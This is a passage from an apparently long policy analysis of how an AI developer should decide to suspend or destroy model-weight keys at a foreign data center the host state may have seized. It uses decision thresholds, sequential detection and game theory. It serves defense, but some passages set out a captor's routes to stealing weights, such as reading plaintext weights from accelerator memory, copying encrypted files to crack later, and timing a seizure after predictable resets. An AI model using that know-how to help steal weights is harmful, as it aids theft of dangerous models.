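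An AI developer can't honestly promise never to suspend a site, because keeping that promise would prevent it from suspending the site in a takeover. It could promise to suspend only for signs that the host has gained control the developer didn't agree to, and never over a trade dispute or a late payment, but the host would have to believe that promise. Just Security argues for formal agreements between governments that guarantee access, and notes that none yet exist. Such an agreement would probably need a security exception, and the two sides would then argue about what it covers.

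A host that loses trust may move its public services to a model it can download and run itself. It may also demand a copy of the keys, or prepare to take over the site before the next suspension. A false alarm could therefore raise the chance of a real takeover, though there is no data on how much.

### What a captor can take, and when

The harm from a real takeover comes in parts, and each becomes irreversible at a different time.

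A captor can start using the running model within minutes if it controls the network and the machines accept its queries. At first it gets only the model's answers, with any refusals and filters still in place. Short-lived permissions can stop further use when they expire, but the developer can't take back the answers the captor already has. If each accelerator produces 500 tokens (pieces of words) per second, an assumed figure, 100,000 accelerators would produce more than 4 trillion tokens in a day. The captor could use these answers to train a weaker imitation of the model without seeing its weights.

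A captor who obtains the key that decrypts the weights can use it on any copy encrypted with it, even after the developer revokes the key. But a credential that only lets a machine request keys is useless once the developer stops answering. If the developer refuses the captor's first request, a captor who has only the credential gains nothing permanent.

Once someone has copied a model's weights in unencrypted form, the loss is permanent. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from IAPS, a think tank that interviewed experts in computer and hardware security, describes frontier weights as the product of investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars and warns that a thief can easily use them. Their commercial value falls as better models appear, but the danger from a model without safeguards may fall more slowly, because a model that could help with a cyberattack last year can still do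 so.

The chips are a separate loss. At an assumed $40,000 each, 100,000 of them are worth $4 billion, although in some deals the host already owns them. A captor could still run another model on them after the developer's keys are revoked, but the site would slowly wear out without spare parts.

### How long does it take to steal the weights?

The time to move a file is its size divided by the link's bandwidth. Two terabytes are 16,000 gigabits, so at 10 gigabits per second the transfer takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

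| Link speed | Time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 100 gigabits per second | 2.7 minutes |

These transfer times matter only once the weights are readable, so they don't mean that the developer has 27 minutes to act. Encrypted weights can be copied just as fast but are useless without the key. A captor can copy the encrypted files on the first day and work on the key afterwards, in which case the transfer adds nothing to the time the theft takes. It can also physically remove a disk instead of sending the files over the network.

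IAPS calls model weights unusually defensible because their size makes them hard to remove covertly. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. At an assumed limit of 50 megabits per second, transferring 2 terabytes would take almost four days, long enough for somebody to notice. Such a limit works well against a hacker or a dishonest employee, but badly against a host that has seized the building, because the host controls the cables and no longer needs to hide.

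The most important number is how long a captor would need to make the weights readable, and nobody has published it for a state that has seized an AI site. Confidential computing lengthens that time, although attackers with physical access have defeated some versions of it. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that even on protected machines, the weights stay unencrypted in the accelerators' memory while the model runs, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. The hardware restricts who can read that memory, but an attacker who gets past the restriction can read the weights.

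Jain and colleagues propose scattering a model's weights across memory so that a raw copy doesn't form a working model. In their tests on openly available models, this barely slowed the machines. They describe the aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy", and the method doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the software running the model. It might still give a developer more time after a takeover, but they don't estimate how many hours, so a developer can't count on a particular delay.

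Cutting the power helps more, because accelerator memory soon loses its contents and a restarted machine needs its key again. A captor who wants the weights therefore has a strong reason to keep the machines on.

### The loss that revocation can still prevent

The developer should weigh a false alarm against the loss it can still prevent, which shrinks with delay even as the total damage grows. In its simplest form:

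Preventable loss = L × (1 − F) × r

Here L is the damage if the captor gets the weights, F is the chance that it already has them, and r is the share of the remaining risk that revocation would remove. All three assume that a takeover has happened. r is close to 1 if the machines have lost power and must request keys again. It may be close to 0 if the machines are using long-lived keys and the captor can keep the power on.

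As an invented example, take L as $1 billion and r as 0.8, and let F rise as shown.

| Time since takeover | Chance the weights are gone (F) | Expected loss already suffered | Loss revocation can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1% | $10 million | $792 million |
| 1 day | 10% | $100 million | $720 million |
| 1 week | 50% | $500 million | $400 million |
| 1 month | 90% | $900 million | $80 million |

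After a month, the situation looks ninety times worse than after an hour, and executives will probably feel much more pressure to act, but revocation is worth only a tenth as much. With these figures, waiting from the first hour to the end of the first day gives up $72 million of protection, and waiting until the end of the week gives up another $320 million. If a captor needed only hours to read the weights, most of the loss would occur in the first day.

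What each action still protects depends on how the site gets its keys. The next table assumes that permissions last four hours, that the machines are still in contact and renewing them, and that the captor needs at least several days to make the weights readable.

| Delay | Suspending keys still protects | Destroying keys permanently adds | Stopping updates and customer traffic still protects |
|---|---|---|---|
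| Minutes | The weights, as permissions run out over the next four hours | Safety if somebody later pressures or tricks the developer into releasing keys | All later customer queries, and every future model |
| Hours | The weights, unless the captor has disabled the expiry | The same | The same, minus the queries already exposed |
| Days | Models whose keys and plaintext nobody has captured | The same, for those models only | Later queries and future models |
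| Weeks | Perhaps only models that never ran at the site | Very little | Later queries and future models |

Delay does the most harm when the developer is still in contact with the site and has other reasons to suspect the host, such as a court order or guards who turn the developer's engineers away. A silent site's permissions expire automatically, but a site that stays online and keeps passing attestation will continue to receive keys until someone withholds them.

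In the early rows, suspension protects nearly as well as permanent destruction, and the developer can reverse a suspension. Destruction mainly guards against the developer's own later decisions, for instance if officials threaten its employees, as they did with Google and Apple employees in Moscow.

Covert access usually belongs in the last row, since it can go unnoticed for months, as at jabber.ru, or for more than a year, as at Autistici/Inventati. According to IAPS, Chinese state hacking groups have stayed inside critical American networks for months or even years. A developer that discovers such long-running access should assume that the weights which ran at the site have been stolen. Revoking their keys is still sensible, but it is more urgent to keep newer models away from the site, move customers elsewhere, and warn people who could be attacked with the stolen model.

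## When should the developer revoke?

Whether to revoke depends on how likely a takeover is, how much harm a false alarm would do, and how much loss revocation could still prevent. A short rule combining these is easy to apply, but its inputs are hard to estimate, so a developer also needs to know which decisions would still be right if the estimates were wrong.

### The threshold

Let p be the chance that a takeover has happened, V the preventable loss, and C the cost of a false alarm. Revoking saves V if there has been a takeover and wastes C if there hasn't, so on average it pays when

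p × V > (1 − p) × C

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × V gives

p ÷ (1 − p) > C ÷ V

The left side is the odds of a takeover, so the developer should revoke when those odds exceed the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss that revoking could prevent.

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold probability as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one.

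Suppose the preventable loss is $5 billion, a mistaken suspension costs $10 million, and a mistaken permanent destruction of the keys costs $500 million. The threshold for suspension is then odds of 1 to 500, or a probability of about 0.2%, and the threshold for destruction is odds of 1 to 10, or about 9%.

If a site loses contact 12 times a year for ordinary reasons and has a 1% yearly chance of a takeover, the odds of a takeover start at 1 to 1,200 each time it goes silent. Suspension is justified once the odds reach 1 to 500, which takes evidence that favors a takeover by 2.4 to 1 (1,200 ÷ 500). Destruction is justified once they reach 1 to 10, which takes evidence that favors a takeover by 120 to 1 (1,200 ÷ 10).

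The second figure compares destroying the keys with doing nothing, but a developer that has already suspended the site should compare destruction with keeping the suspension. If the suspension is working, destruction is very hard to justify. Suppose it would prevent another $100 million of losses in a takeover and cost another $490 million if the suspicion is wrong. The odds of a takeover would then have to reach 4.9 to 1, which takes evidence almost 5,900 times as likely in a takeover as in an ordinary outage.

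Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against double counting when the definition of a disease includes the outcome that treatment should prevent. A developer would double count if it estimated the odds that a captor will steal the weights and then also reduced the $5 billion because some captors fail to steal them.

They also note that doctors' real thresholds often differ from the model's, and they add a multiplier for people who weigh harms and benefits differently. A sales director who minds a dollar lost to a false alarm five times as much as a dollar lost to theft would want odds of 1 to 100 before suspending. The director's disagreement with someone who weighs the two losses equally is about values, so more evidence about the site wouldn't settle it.

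### Combining evidence

Bayes' rule is simplest when written with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

With several pieces of evidence, the developer multiplies by a ratio for each one, but each ratio has to account for the evidence already counted. The ratio for a second signal is how often it appears in takeovers that also show the first signal, divided by how often it appears in outages that also show the first signal. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, handle dependent measurements this way, by making each probability conditional on all the earlier measurements.

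Suppose a site's machines go silent and the developer then finds that the cameras, badge records and desk phones have stopped too. Each of these three failures happens in 50% of takeovers and 10% of ordinary losses of contact, a ratio of 5. Multiplying the three ratios gives 125, which passes the threshold of 120 for destroying the keys. But if all three systems run over one cable, they always fail together, so the second and third failures add no evidence. The correct ratio is then 5, and a developer that multiplied would destroy its keys on too little evidence.

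Treating related signals as independent doesn't always exaggerate the evidence. Bischof and colleagues recorded how often each of their three signals dropped in national internet shutdowns and in spontaneous outages:

| Signal | Shutdowns | Spontaneous outages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to probes | 98.4% | 97.7% | 1.01 |
| Announced addresses | 99.5% | 92.0% | 1.08 |
| Stray traffic | 96.2% | 65.4% | 1.47 |
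| All three together | 94.5% | 55.3% | 1.71 |

Multiplying the three separate ratios gives 1.60, slightly less than the measured 1.71. These figures are for whole countries, not seized buildings, but they show why a developer should measure its signals in combination where it can.

### A 24-hour case

Suppose that a site's telemetry stops at midnight. All the percentages below are assumed, and each takes the earlier events into account.

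| Hour | Event | In takeovers | In ordinary outages | Ratio | Odds of a takeover | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Telemetry stops | – | – | – | 1 to 1,200 | 0.08% |
| 1 | Neighbors are still online | 60% | 30% | 2 | 1 to 600 | 0.17% |
| 6 | Employee misses a check-in | 70% | 10% | 7 | 1 to 86 | 1.2% |
| 20 | Unknown chip asks for a key | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | 1 to 4.3 | 19% |

The silence gets no ratio of its own because the starting odds already apply to a site that has lost contact, and a separate ratio would count the same evidence twice.

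At 1 a.m. the developer finds that other companies' servers in the building still respond, so a blackout of the whole building is very unlikely. The odds of a takeover double, but the evidence is still short of the ratio of 2.4 needed for suspension. If those servers had been offline, the ratio would have been 40% ÷ 70%, or 0.57, and the odds would have fallen to about 1 to 2,100. A developer that records only the alarming results will calculate rising odds of a takeover in every outage.

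On an ordinary day, the missed check-in at 6 a.m. would have a ratio of 35 if employees miss 2% of calls. During an outage, they may be busy with repairs or their phones may depend on the failed connection, so the table uses a 10% miss rate, which lowers the ratio to 7. That still raises the odds well above 1 to 500, so the developer suspends the site. The suspension has no visible effect yet because the machines already can't reach the key server.

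At 8 p.m. the connection returns, and the machines request keys. One request comes from a chip that isn't on the developer's list. Technicians often replace parts after an outage, so an unlisted chip is weaker evidence than it would be on a day without an outage, but it still raises the chance of a takeover to 19%.

The developer keeps the keys and still refuses to release them, because the site is already suspended and the odds are far below the 4.9 to 1 needed to justify destroying the keys in that case. If the alternative were to do nothing, a combined ratio of 120 would justify destroying them, and the ratio is now 280.

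At midnight the operator produces a repair order for the chip, and the manufacturer confirms that it sold the part to the operator last year. If such an explanation is available in 80% of outages and 8% of takeovers, the odds of a takeover fall to 1 to 43. An outage is now much more likely, but suspension is still justified until somebody has checked further. This can be hard to explain to a customer, because the developer is withholding service even though it thinks a takeover is improbable.

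### How fragile is the answer?

The next table shows how much the evidence must favor a takeover when one input changes.

| Change | Ratio needed to suspend | Ratio needed to destroy keys |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 120 |
| Yearly chance of a takeover is 0.1% | 24 | 1,200 |
| Yearly chance of a takeover is 10% | 0.24 | 12 |
| One ordinary loss of contact a year | 0.2 | 10 |
| Preventable loss is $500 million | 24 | 1,200 |
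| False alarms cost three times as much | 7.2 | 360 |

If the ratio needed for suspension is below 1, the developer should suspend as soon as contact breaks, even if the first evidence is mildly reassuring. That ratio could be anywhere from 0.09 to 65 if the starting odds, the preventable loss and the harm from a false alarm are each wrong by a factor of three and all three errors push it the same way. Two sensible people could therefore use the same rule and reach opposite decisions after the first hour.

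By the end of the 24-hour case, the decision to suspend is much less sensitive to the assumptions. If all three ratios up to the unknown chip were half as large and takeovers were ten times rarer than assumed, the odds would be about 1 to 340, still above the threshold of 1 to 500. The same evidence is not good enough for destruction, which, unlike suspension, can't be reversed. Halving the ratios alone would cut the odds to 1 to 34, and destruction requires 1 to 10 even when the only alternative is doing nothing.

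The developer also has good data for only one half of each ratio. It can measure how often its employees miss check-ins or its operator installs an unlisted part in ordinary months, but it has no comparable record for takeovers. It would do better to write down a range for each ratio and see whether the decision changes between the two ends.

The rule also leaves out the developer's usual option of waiting an hour to learn more. If each hour of a captor's progress makes 1% of the preventable loss unavoidable, an hour's delay costs $50 million in a real takeover. At odds of 1 to 600 of a takeover, the average cost is about $83,000, so it is probably worth waiting for a phone call that might settle the matter. At odds of 1 to 86, the average cost rises to about $580,000.

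### Watching a site over time

In the 24-hour case, the developer knows when the trouble began. It may also need to detect covert access at a site that stays online, where small anomalies appear over weeks and a takeover could begin on any day. Statisticians call this kind of problem sequential detection, because the observer decides after each observation whether to stop or keep watching.

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) deals with the simpler problem in which one of two explanations has been true from the start. The observer adds the logarithm of each likelihood ratio to a running total. Evidence for a takeover raises the total, and evidence for an outage lowers it. The observer concludes that there was a takeover if the total reaches an upper limit, concludes that there was an outage if it reaches a lower limit, and otherwise waits for more evidence.

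The test's limits control how often it errs. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) gives a bound under which an upper limit of 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100) keeps the chance of a false alarm at 1% or less. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average than this one. However, a developer has neither the independent observations nor the known probabilities that their proof assumes.

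If the starting odds are 1 to 1,200, a combined likelihood ratio of 100 raises them only to 1 to 12, so most alarms would still be false.

#### Page's running score

Wald's test is a poor fit for a site that has behaved normally for months. Every quiet day lowers the total, so by the time a takeover begins, the total may be so low that new evidence takes weeks to raise it again. The statistician E. S. Page solved this with the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which never goes below zero:

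new score = max(0, old score + ln LR)

Here LR is the likelihood ratio of the latest observation, and the developer raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen limit. For a low rate of false alarms, the average delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln(T) ÷ D

T is the average time between false alarms, and D is the average amount each observation adds to the logarithm once a takeover has begun.

Suppose that at least one machine restarts without explanation in 5% of hours at a normal site and in 20% of hours under covert access. An hour with such a restart adds ln(20 ÷ 5), or 1.39, to the score, and an hour without one subtracts 0.17. The average hour under covert access therefore adds 0.2 × 1.39 − 0.8 × 0.17, or about 0.14.

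| Average time between false alarms | Limit | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6.6 | 47 hours |
| 1 year | 9.1 | 65 hours |
| 10 years | 11.4 | 81 hours |

Reducing false alarms from one a year to one every ten years adds only about 16 hours of delay. Better evidence would change the delay more. For example, if unexplained restarts occurred in 50% of hours under covert access, the delay at one false alarm a year would fall from 65 hours to about 11.

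Veeravalli and Banerjee report the same pattern in simulations where the average of a measurement shifts by one standard deviation. Cutting the chance of a false alarm from 0.56% to 0.056% lengthened the average delay from 13.9 observations to 18.6.

#### Two ways to define the best detector

Albert Shiryaev assumed that the observer can assign a probability to the change beginning in each period. He found that, for a given chance of a false alarm, the average delay is shortest when the observer, after each observation, updates the probability that the change has begun and raises the alarm once it passes a fixed level. This is the developer's threshold rule, applied hour by hour.

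Gary Lorden judged detectors without assuming a starting probability. For a given false-alarm rate, he measured a detector's average delay when the change comes at the worst possible moment, after the most misleading run of observations. Page's method turned out to be the best possible by that measure. Lorden's standard seems better when the host can choose when to act. But his theory still assumes that the observer knows what the data will look like after the change, and a host that anticipates the rule can alter what the data look like too.

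If a takeover leaves almost no trace in the data, D is close to zero and waiting for evidence won't help. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that Shiryaev's method then comes to depend only on the starting probability, and raises the alarm after a set time whatever the observations are. This is a reason for the developer to send trusted engineers to inspect the hardware on a fixed schedule, even at a site that has never raised an alarm.

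### From closer checks to destroyed keys

*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat suspected malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be almost certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy. Similarly, suspension may be justified even when a takeover isn't very probable, but the developer should be almost certain of one before destroying keys.

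Doctors can also order a test. Pauker and Kassirer (1980) calculated two thresholds in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. Below the lower threshold the doctor should do nothing, and above the upper one the doctor should treat at once. A test is worthwhile only between the two, where its result could change the decision.

A developer can use the same reasoning to decide which checks are worth making. Suppose the threshold for suspension is 1 to 500, and a check multiplies the odds of a takeover by 10 if the site fails it and divides them by 5 if the site passes. The check can change the decision only if the odds beforehand are between 1 to 5,000 and 1 to 100. A site that has just gone silent, at 1 to 1,200, is within that range.

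The developer should check its own equipment as one of its first steps. Bischof and colleagues looked at unrelated parts of the world before recording a drop as an outage. If the same drop appeared there, they excluded the event because the fault was probably in their measuring system. Likewise, a developer whose sites in three countries all go silent in the same minute should suspect its own monitoring first.

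When checks aren't enough, the developer can act in steps. In the next table, the first three steps together prevent the assumed $5 billion of losses, and destroying the keys prevents the further $100 million assumed earlier. Each row shows only the costs and benefits that step adds to the steps above it.

| Step | Added cost if wrong | Added loss prevented | Odds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse keys to machines with strange reports | $40,000 | $400 million | 1 to 10,000 |
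| Suspend the newest model | $4 million | $4 billion | 1 to 1,000 |
| Suspend the older models too | $6 million | $600 million | 1 to 100 |
| Destroy the keys | $490 million | $100 million | 4.9 to 1 |

With these steps, the developer in the 24-hour case would have acted earlier. At 1 a.m., with odds of 1 to 600, it would have suspended its newest model and left the older ones available to hospitals and government offices. At 6 a.m., it would have suspended the older models too. Treating the site as a single unit delayed the most valuable step, suspending the newest model, by five hours because the developer had to take it together with the least valuable one.

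### What browsers do when a check gets no answer

Web browsers have to make a similar decision. A website's certificate can last for months, and the authority that issued it may revoke it early, for instance if somebody steals its key. For years, browsers checked with the authority's server whether a certificate was still valid, but sometimes the server didn't respond.

ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a post on a Chrome developer's blog, describes the two possible policies for a browser that can't find out whether a certificate has been revoked. Under "hard-fail" it rejects the certificate, and under "soft-fail" it accepts it. Browsers chose soft-fail because certificate authorities' servers are sometimes unreachable, and hotel networks often block them until the guest has logged in. Hard-fail would also have let an attacker take down large numbers of websites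 by overloading one authority's server.

But soft-fail stops protecting users just when somebody is attacking. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares it to a seat belt "that snaps when you crash". An attacker must intercept the victim's traffic to use a stolen certificate, and anyone who can do that can usually block the revocation check too. A state that controls the cables into a country can do both to everyone there.

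If an AI server keeps running whenever the key server doesn't answer, the host can unplug the cable to prevent the developer's revocation from taking effect. If the server stops instead, the host gains nothing by cutting the connection, but accidental damage to the cable can interrupt the service.

Hard-fail should be more practical for a developer than for a browser maker, because the developer has only a few sites and can give each one a second link and a second key server. Even for browsers, the case against hard-fail may be weaker than it looked. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* sets hard-fail "to the greatest extent possible" as a goal, and GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* reports using it in Firefox without any problems, though that is one organization's experience. But the developer is worse off in that the software that has to stop the model runs on machines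 the captor holds, whereas a browser runs on the computer of the person it protects.

Browser makers have since found ways to avoid live revocation checks. Chrome's developers began sending browsers a list of important revocations. An attacker then has to block updates continuously from the moment of revocation, which is much harder than blocking a single check. According to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025), Chrome's list covers only about 1% of revocations, while Firefox now updates a compact list of all of them every 12 hours. This works well for a laptop that moves between networks, but it would do little against a host that controls the building and can block updates indefinitely.

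Short lifetimes carry over better. In *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, McPherrin (2026) announced that Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, now offers certificates that last 160 hours, because revocation is "unreliable". It also plans to shorten its standard certificates from 90 days to 45. The six-day certificates don't include an address where a browser could check for revocation (Let's Encrypt, 2025). If somebody steals the key, they can use it only until the certificate expires.

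### Keys that lapse unless renewed

With short-lived keys, the developer decides at each renewal whether to extend access. If the developer is undecided, the keys expire and access ends, which is the safer outcome. Long-lived keys keep working until somebody notices a problem and revokes them.

This helps only if renewal involves a real decision. A site with 12,500 servers and four-hour permissions makes 75,000 renewals a day, which no person could review. The developer's server will approve them automatically if attestation passes, and attestation can keep passing during a takeover. ImperialViolet describes the same problem with websites. A certificate authority confirms who owns a website by sending an email or looking for a special page on it, so an attacker who controls the website can keep obtaining new certificates.

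Renewal should therefore depend on at least one thing that the host can't supply from inside the building. The developer could, for example, have its server renew individual machines automatically, but only while the whole site has a valid daily authorization. Someone in the developer's home country would sign that authorization after reviewing the staff check-ins, the legal notices and the outside measurements. If that person forgot to sign, a healthy site would be suspended, so the system needs a loud reminder and a deputy who can sign instead.

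The timing of renewals matters too. If machines ask for a new four-hour permission only when the old one runs out, a one-hour cable fault stops about a quarter of them. If they ask every two hours, each always has at least two hours left, so a fault shorter than that stops none. A captor who cuts the cable can then run each machine for another two to four hours, compared with zero to four under the first arrangement.

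### Should silence suspend a site automatically?

The best argument for automatic suspension is that it costs very little at a site nobody can reach. If the site's customers have already lost service, the only added cost is the time the machines take to restart once the connection returns. For 100,000 chips at $3 an hour, one extra hour costs $300,000. Dividing that by $5 billion gives a threshold of about 1 to 17,000. The odds of a takeover at a silent site start at 1 to 1,200, which is already above the threshold, so the developer doesn't need any further evidence.

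An automatic rule also leaves nobody to threaten or persuade. It works at any hour, even if staff have stopped believing alarms. If the developer has announced the rule in advance, the host has less reason to take a suspension as an accusation or to look for an informant.

One argument for human judgment is that a site can lose contact with its developer and still be useful. If a government shuts down international traffic, or ships' anchors cut the undersea cables, hospitals in the same country may still reach the model over local lines. An automatic suspension would cut off working services during an emergency. If the suspension costs $10 million, the threshold returns to 1 to 500, and loss of contact alone doesn't justify suspending the site.

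People can also recognize situations that the designers of a rule didn't expect. A fault in the developer's key server would make an automatic system suspend every site at once, and an attacker could cause this by overloading the server. Bischof and colleagues hope to build a tool that identifies government shutdowns automatically, but they caution that much of the political data it would need isn't updated fast enough, and that a government's behavior can change suddenly. An automatic rule for takeovers would have the same problems, and there are far fewer past cases to base it on.

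Once the connection is down, however, no one at home can renew permissions. By choosing how long permissions last, the developer has in effect already decided when to revoke them. If the host doesn't interfere with it, a backup satellite link would restore some of that choice, because a signed renewal is a tiny message.

Automatic suspension therefore looks right for the newest and most valuable model, with permissions that last a few hours. Older models that serve hospitals could have permissions that last several days, since the developer loses less if a captor takes them. Destroying keys should always require a human decision, because waiting a day does little harm when the site is already suspended. A site that stays online also needs human judgment, because a rule that responds to silence will never take effect there.

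### Who decides, and what to settle in advance

A duty officer should be able to suspend a site without asking anyone. An officer who has to wake three executives first will hesitate, and the first hours may be the most valuable. Lifting a suspension or lengthening permissions should require two people, since a host country that wants the keys will pressure whoever can approve those steps. Destruction can wait for senior executives to approve it. None of these people should live or have close family in the host country, and the person responsible for the site's revenue should be able to advise on these decisions but not veto them.

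Governments may want a say in the decision. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) proposes that American AI deals in the Gulf include automatic "snapbacks", which would reduce a partner's computing quota and block sensitive features if restricted suppliers or personnel become involved. Access would return only after somebody verified the fix. *Silicon Statecraft* also recommends agreeing in advance which public and private bodies may respond in a crisis. Clear authority would save time, but giving Washington a role would increase the host's fear of a foreign off-switch. The developer should at least settle whether an American official can order a suspension or only request one, and tell the host.

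Before the first machine goes abroad, the developer should also have written down:

- its estimates of the preventable loss and the cost of a false alarm, for each model at the site
- a range for the likelihood ratio of each expected signal, and which signals share a cable, a power supply or a witness
- how long each model's permissions last, and who signs the daily authorization
- which customers move to another site or an older model, and who calls them
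- what the duty officer tells the host, in words that a lawyer has already approved

People who estimate these figures during a crisis will be tempted to choose ones that support what they already want to do. Regular drills would show whether the figures are usable and whether the officer can reach everyone on the list. If the people in charge still can't agree before the permissions run out, the developer should let them lapse, because it can reverse a suspension the next morning.

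## What if the host stages an outage?

A host that plans a takeover can disconnect the site itself and blame a damaged cable. The threshold rule's arithmetic is still valid, but it needs an estimate of how often each signal appears in a takeover, and a host that has learned the rule can change that frequency. Cables and transformers fail at the same rate whatever the developer is watching for. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) similarly distinguishes random accidents, which involve no opponent, from violations by someone who plans around the inspections.

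### When the host chooses the signals

In an earlier example, unscheduled server openings followed 40% of takeovers and 2% of network failures. Suppose some captors know the developer watches for these openings and keep them to the 2% rate seen after network failures.

| Captors who avoid the signal | Openings in takeovers | Ratio if servers open | Ratio if they stay closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20 | 0.61 |
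| Half | 21% | 10.5 | 0.81 |
| All | 2% | 1 | 1 |

The developer doesn't know which row applies. If it treats closed servers as reassuring, it will be most reassured when the captors are best prepared. It is safer to assign a likelihood ratio of 1 to any reassuring evidence the host controls, and to give alarming evidence part of its usual weight, since some captors will be careless or in a hurry.

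An alarm may be useful even if it never goes off, because a captor who leaves the servers closed to avoid triggering it can't do whatever it wanted to do inside them.

Companies that tune fraud-detection software have a similar problem. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2004), in *Configuration of Detection Software*, compared firms that assume a fixed rate of fraud with firms that expect fraudsters to adapt. Assuming a fixed rate usually cost more, because it often made the software too strict or too lax, but it did as well or better in some cases where the two methods gave similar settings. The adaptive method also requires knowing what each fraudster stands to gain, which is hard to estimate. Van Binsbergen and Marx (2007), in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, replied that ordinary decision analysis can handle strategic opponents in many situations. A developer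 probably doesn't have to abandon its threshold, but should test it against ratios that a well-informed host would choose.

### FlipIt: how often to take back control

A developer can also take back control on a schedule, without waiting for evidence. It might replace the keys, reinstall the software from a clean copy and restart the machines. van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, created a game about how often to do this. Two players compete for one resource. Either can seize it at any moment by paying a fixed cost, and neither can see who holds it without making a move. Each player's payoff is

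share of time in control − cost of a move × moves per day

Suppose both players move at regular intervals and neither knows when the other's next move will come. Let d be the developer's resets per day and h the host's takeovers per day, with h no larger than d. The host then acts in a share h/d of the intervals between resets, and on average holds the site for half of each such interval. The payoffs are

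developer: 1 − h/(2d) − k<sub>d</sub> × d

host: h/(2d) − k<sub>h</sub> × h

where k<sub>d</sub> and k<sub>h</sub> are the costs of a move, measured in days of control.

In an invented example, each reset subtracts the equivalent of 0.1 days of control from the developer's payoff, and each covert takeover subtracts 5 days from the host's. The host's payoff is positive only if 1/(2d) is more than 5, where d is the number of resets per day, which means fewer than one reset every 10 days. At the game's equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing its rate alone, the developer resets every 10 days and the host attacks once every 500. The developer controls the site 99% of the time and loses the equivalent of another 1% to resets, for a payoff of 0.98.

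A real host would do better than this, because it can see the machines restart. Once it knows the schedule, it can act just after each reset and keep control until the next one. With resets every 10 days, it would hold the site almost all the time. To make this not worthwhile for the host, the developer has to reset more often than once every 5 days.

Random timing removes this advantage. If the chance of a reset is the same at every moment, the time since the last reset does not help predict the next one. The table compares fixed and random resets that both occur, on average, slightly more often than once every 5 days.

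| Resets | If a takeover costs the host 5 days | If it costs only 2.5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed intervals | Host stays out | Host holds the site nearly all the time |
| Random intervals | Host stays out | Host holds the site about 48% of the time |

If the developer has judged the host's costs correctly, random timing gains nothing. If it has overestimated them by a factor of two, random timing still leaves it in control about half the time. In simulations by van Dijk and colleagues, a fixed wait followed by a random one worked better than purely random timing, raising the defender's payoff by 15% to 140%.

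Several of the game's assumptions fail at a data center:

- *BG-FlipIn* (2025), a later extension, notes that players in FlipIt hold the whole resource or none of it. At a foreign site the host can hold the building while the developer holds the keys.
- A move always succeeds. A remote reset can't remove soldiers from a building, and it may never reach machines whose cable the host has cut.
- Control is worth the same every day. van Dijk and colleagues say their model suits an attacker who wants lasting control rather than a single success, but copying the weights is a single success.

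The reset intervals in the example therefore can't be used to set the schedule at a real site. The advice to make resets cheap and their timing hard to predict doesn't depend on the exact numbers, but a reset protects the weights only if it happens before the captor can read them.

### Why inspections should be partly random

Inspection games model the choice between checking and trusting. The field grew out of arms-control studies in the 1960s and now also covers accounting, insurance and pollution (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*). In an ordinary statistical test, an inspector weighs false alarms against missed violations. An inspection game adds an opponent who decides whether to violate.

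Consider one round of such a game. The developer either runs a full inspection or doesn't, and the host either honors the agreement or secretly takes over. An inspection catches 80% of takeovers and raises a false alarm at 10% of honest sites. A false alarm costs the developer $10 million and the host $5 million. A takeover that the developer catches costs each side $100 million, and one that it misses costs the developer $1 billion and gains the host $100 million. All of these figures are invented. The average payoffs, in millions of dollars with the developer's first, are:

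| | Host honors the agreement | Host takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Developer inspects | −1, −0.5 | −280, −60 |
| Developer doesn't inspect | 0, 0 | −1,000, +100 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the developer always inspects, the host behaves, and the developer could then save money by not inspecting. If the developer never inspects, the host takes over. In the only equilibrium, both act unpredictably.

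Let p be the chance of an inspection. The host has no reason to prefer either choice when

−0.5p = −60p + 100(1 − p)

which gives p = 63%. If the developer inspects less often than that, a takeover pays. Let t be the chance of a takeover. The developer has no reason to prefer either choice when

−1(1 − t) − 280t = −1,000t

which gives t = 1/721, or 0.14%.

The second result depends only on the developer's own costs. If a false alarm cost the developer $50 million rather than $10 million, the chance of a takeover would rise to about 0.7%, because the host would know the developer was more reluctant to inspect. Cheap, reversible suspensions may therefore deter takeovers as well as save money.

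Inspections catch fewer violators when they stop being random, as Munich's public transport shows. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, calculates that the best probability of checking a passenger is the fare divided by the fine, so with a €3 fare and a €60 fine, inspectors should check one passenger in 20. Munich's figures were close to his formula, yet the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. One reason Avenhaus gives is that habitual fare dodgers recognized the inspectors and avoided them.

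#### Announcing the false-alarm rate

Avenhaus then changes the game. The inspector now always checks, chooses how sensitive the test is, and announces the choice in a way the other side believes. Suppose that the developer has three settings, with the same costs as before:

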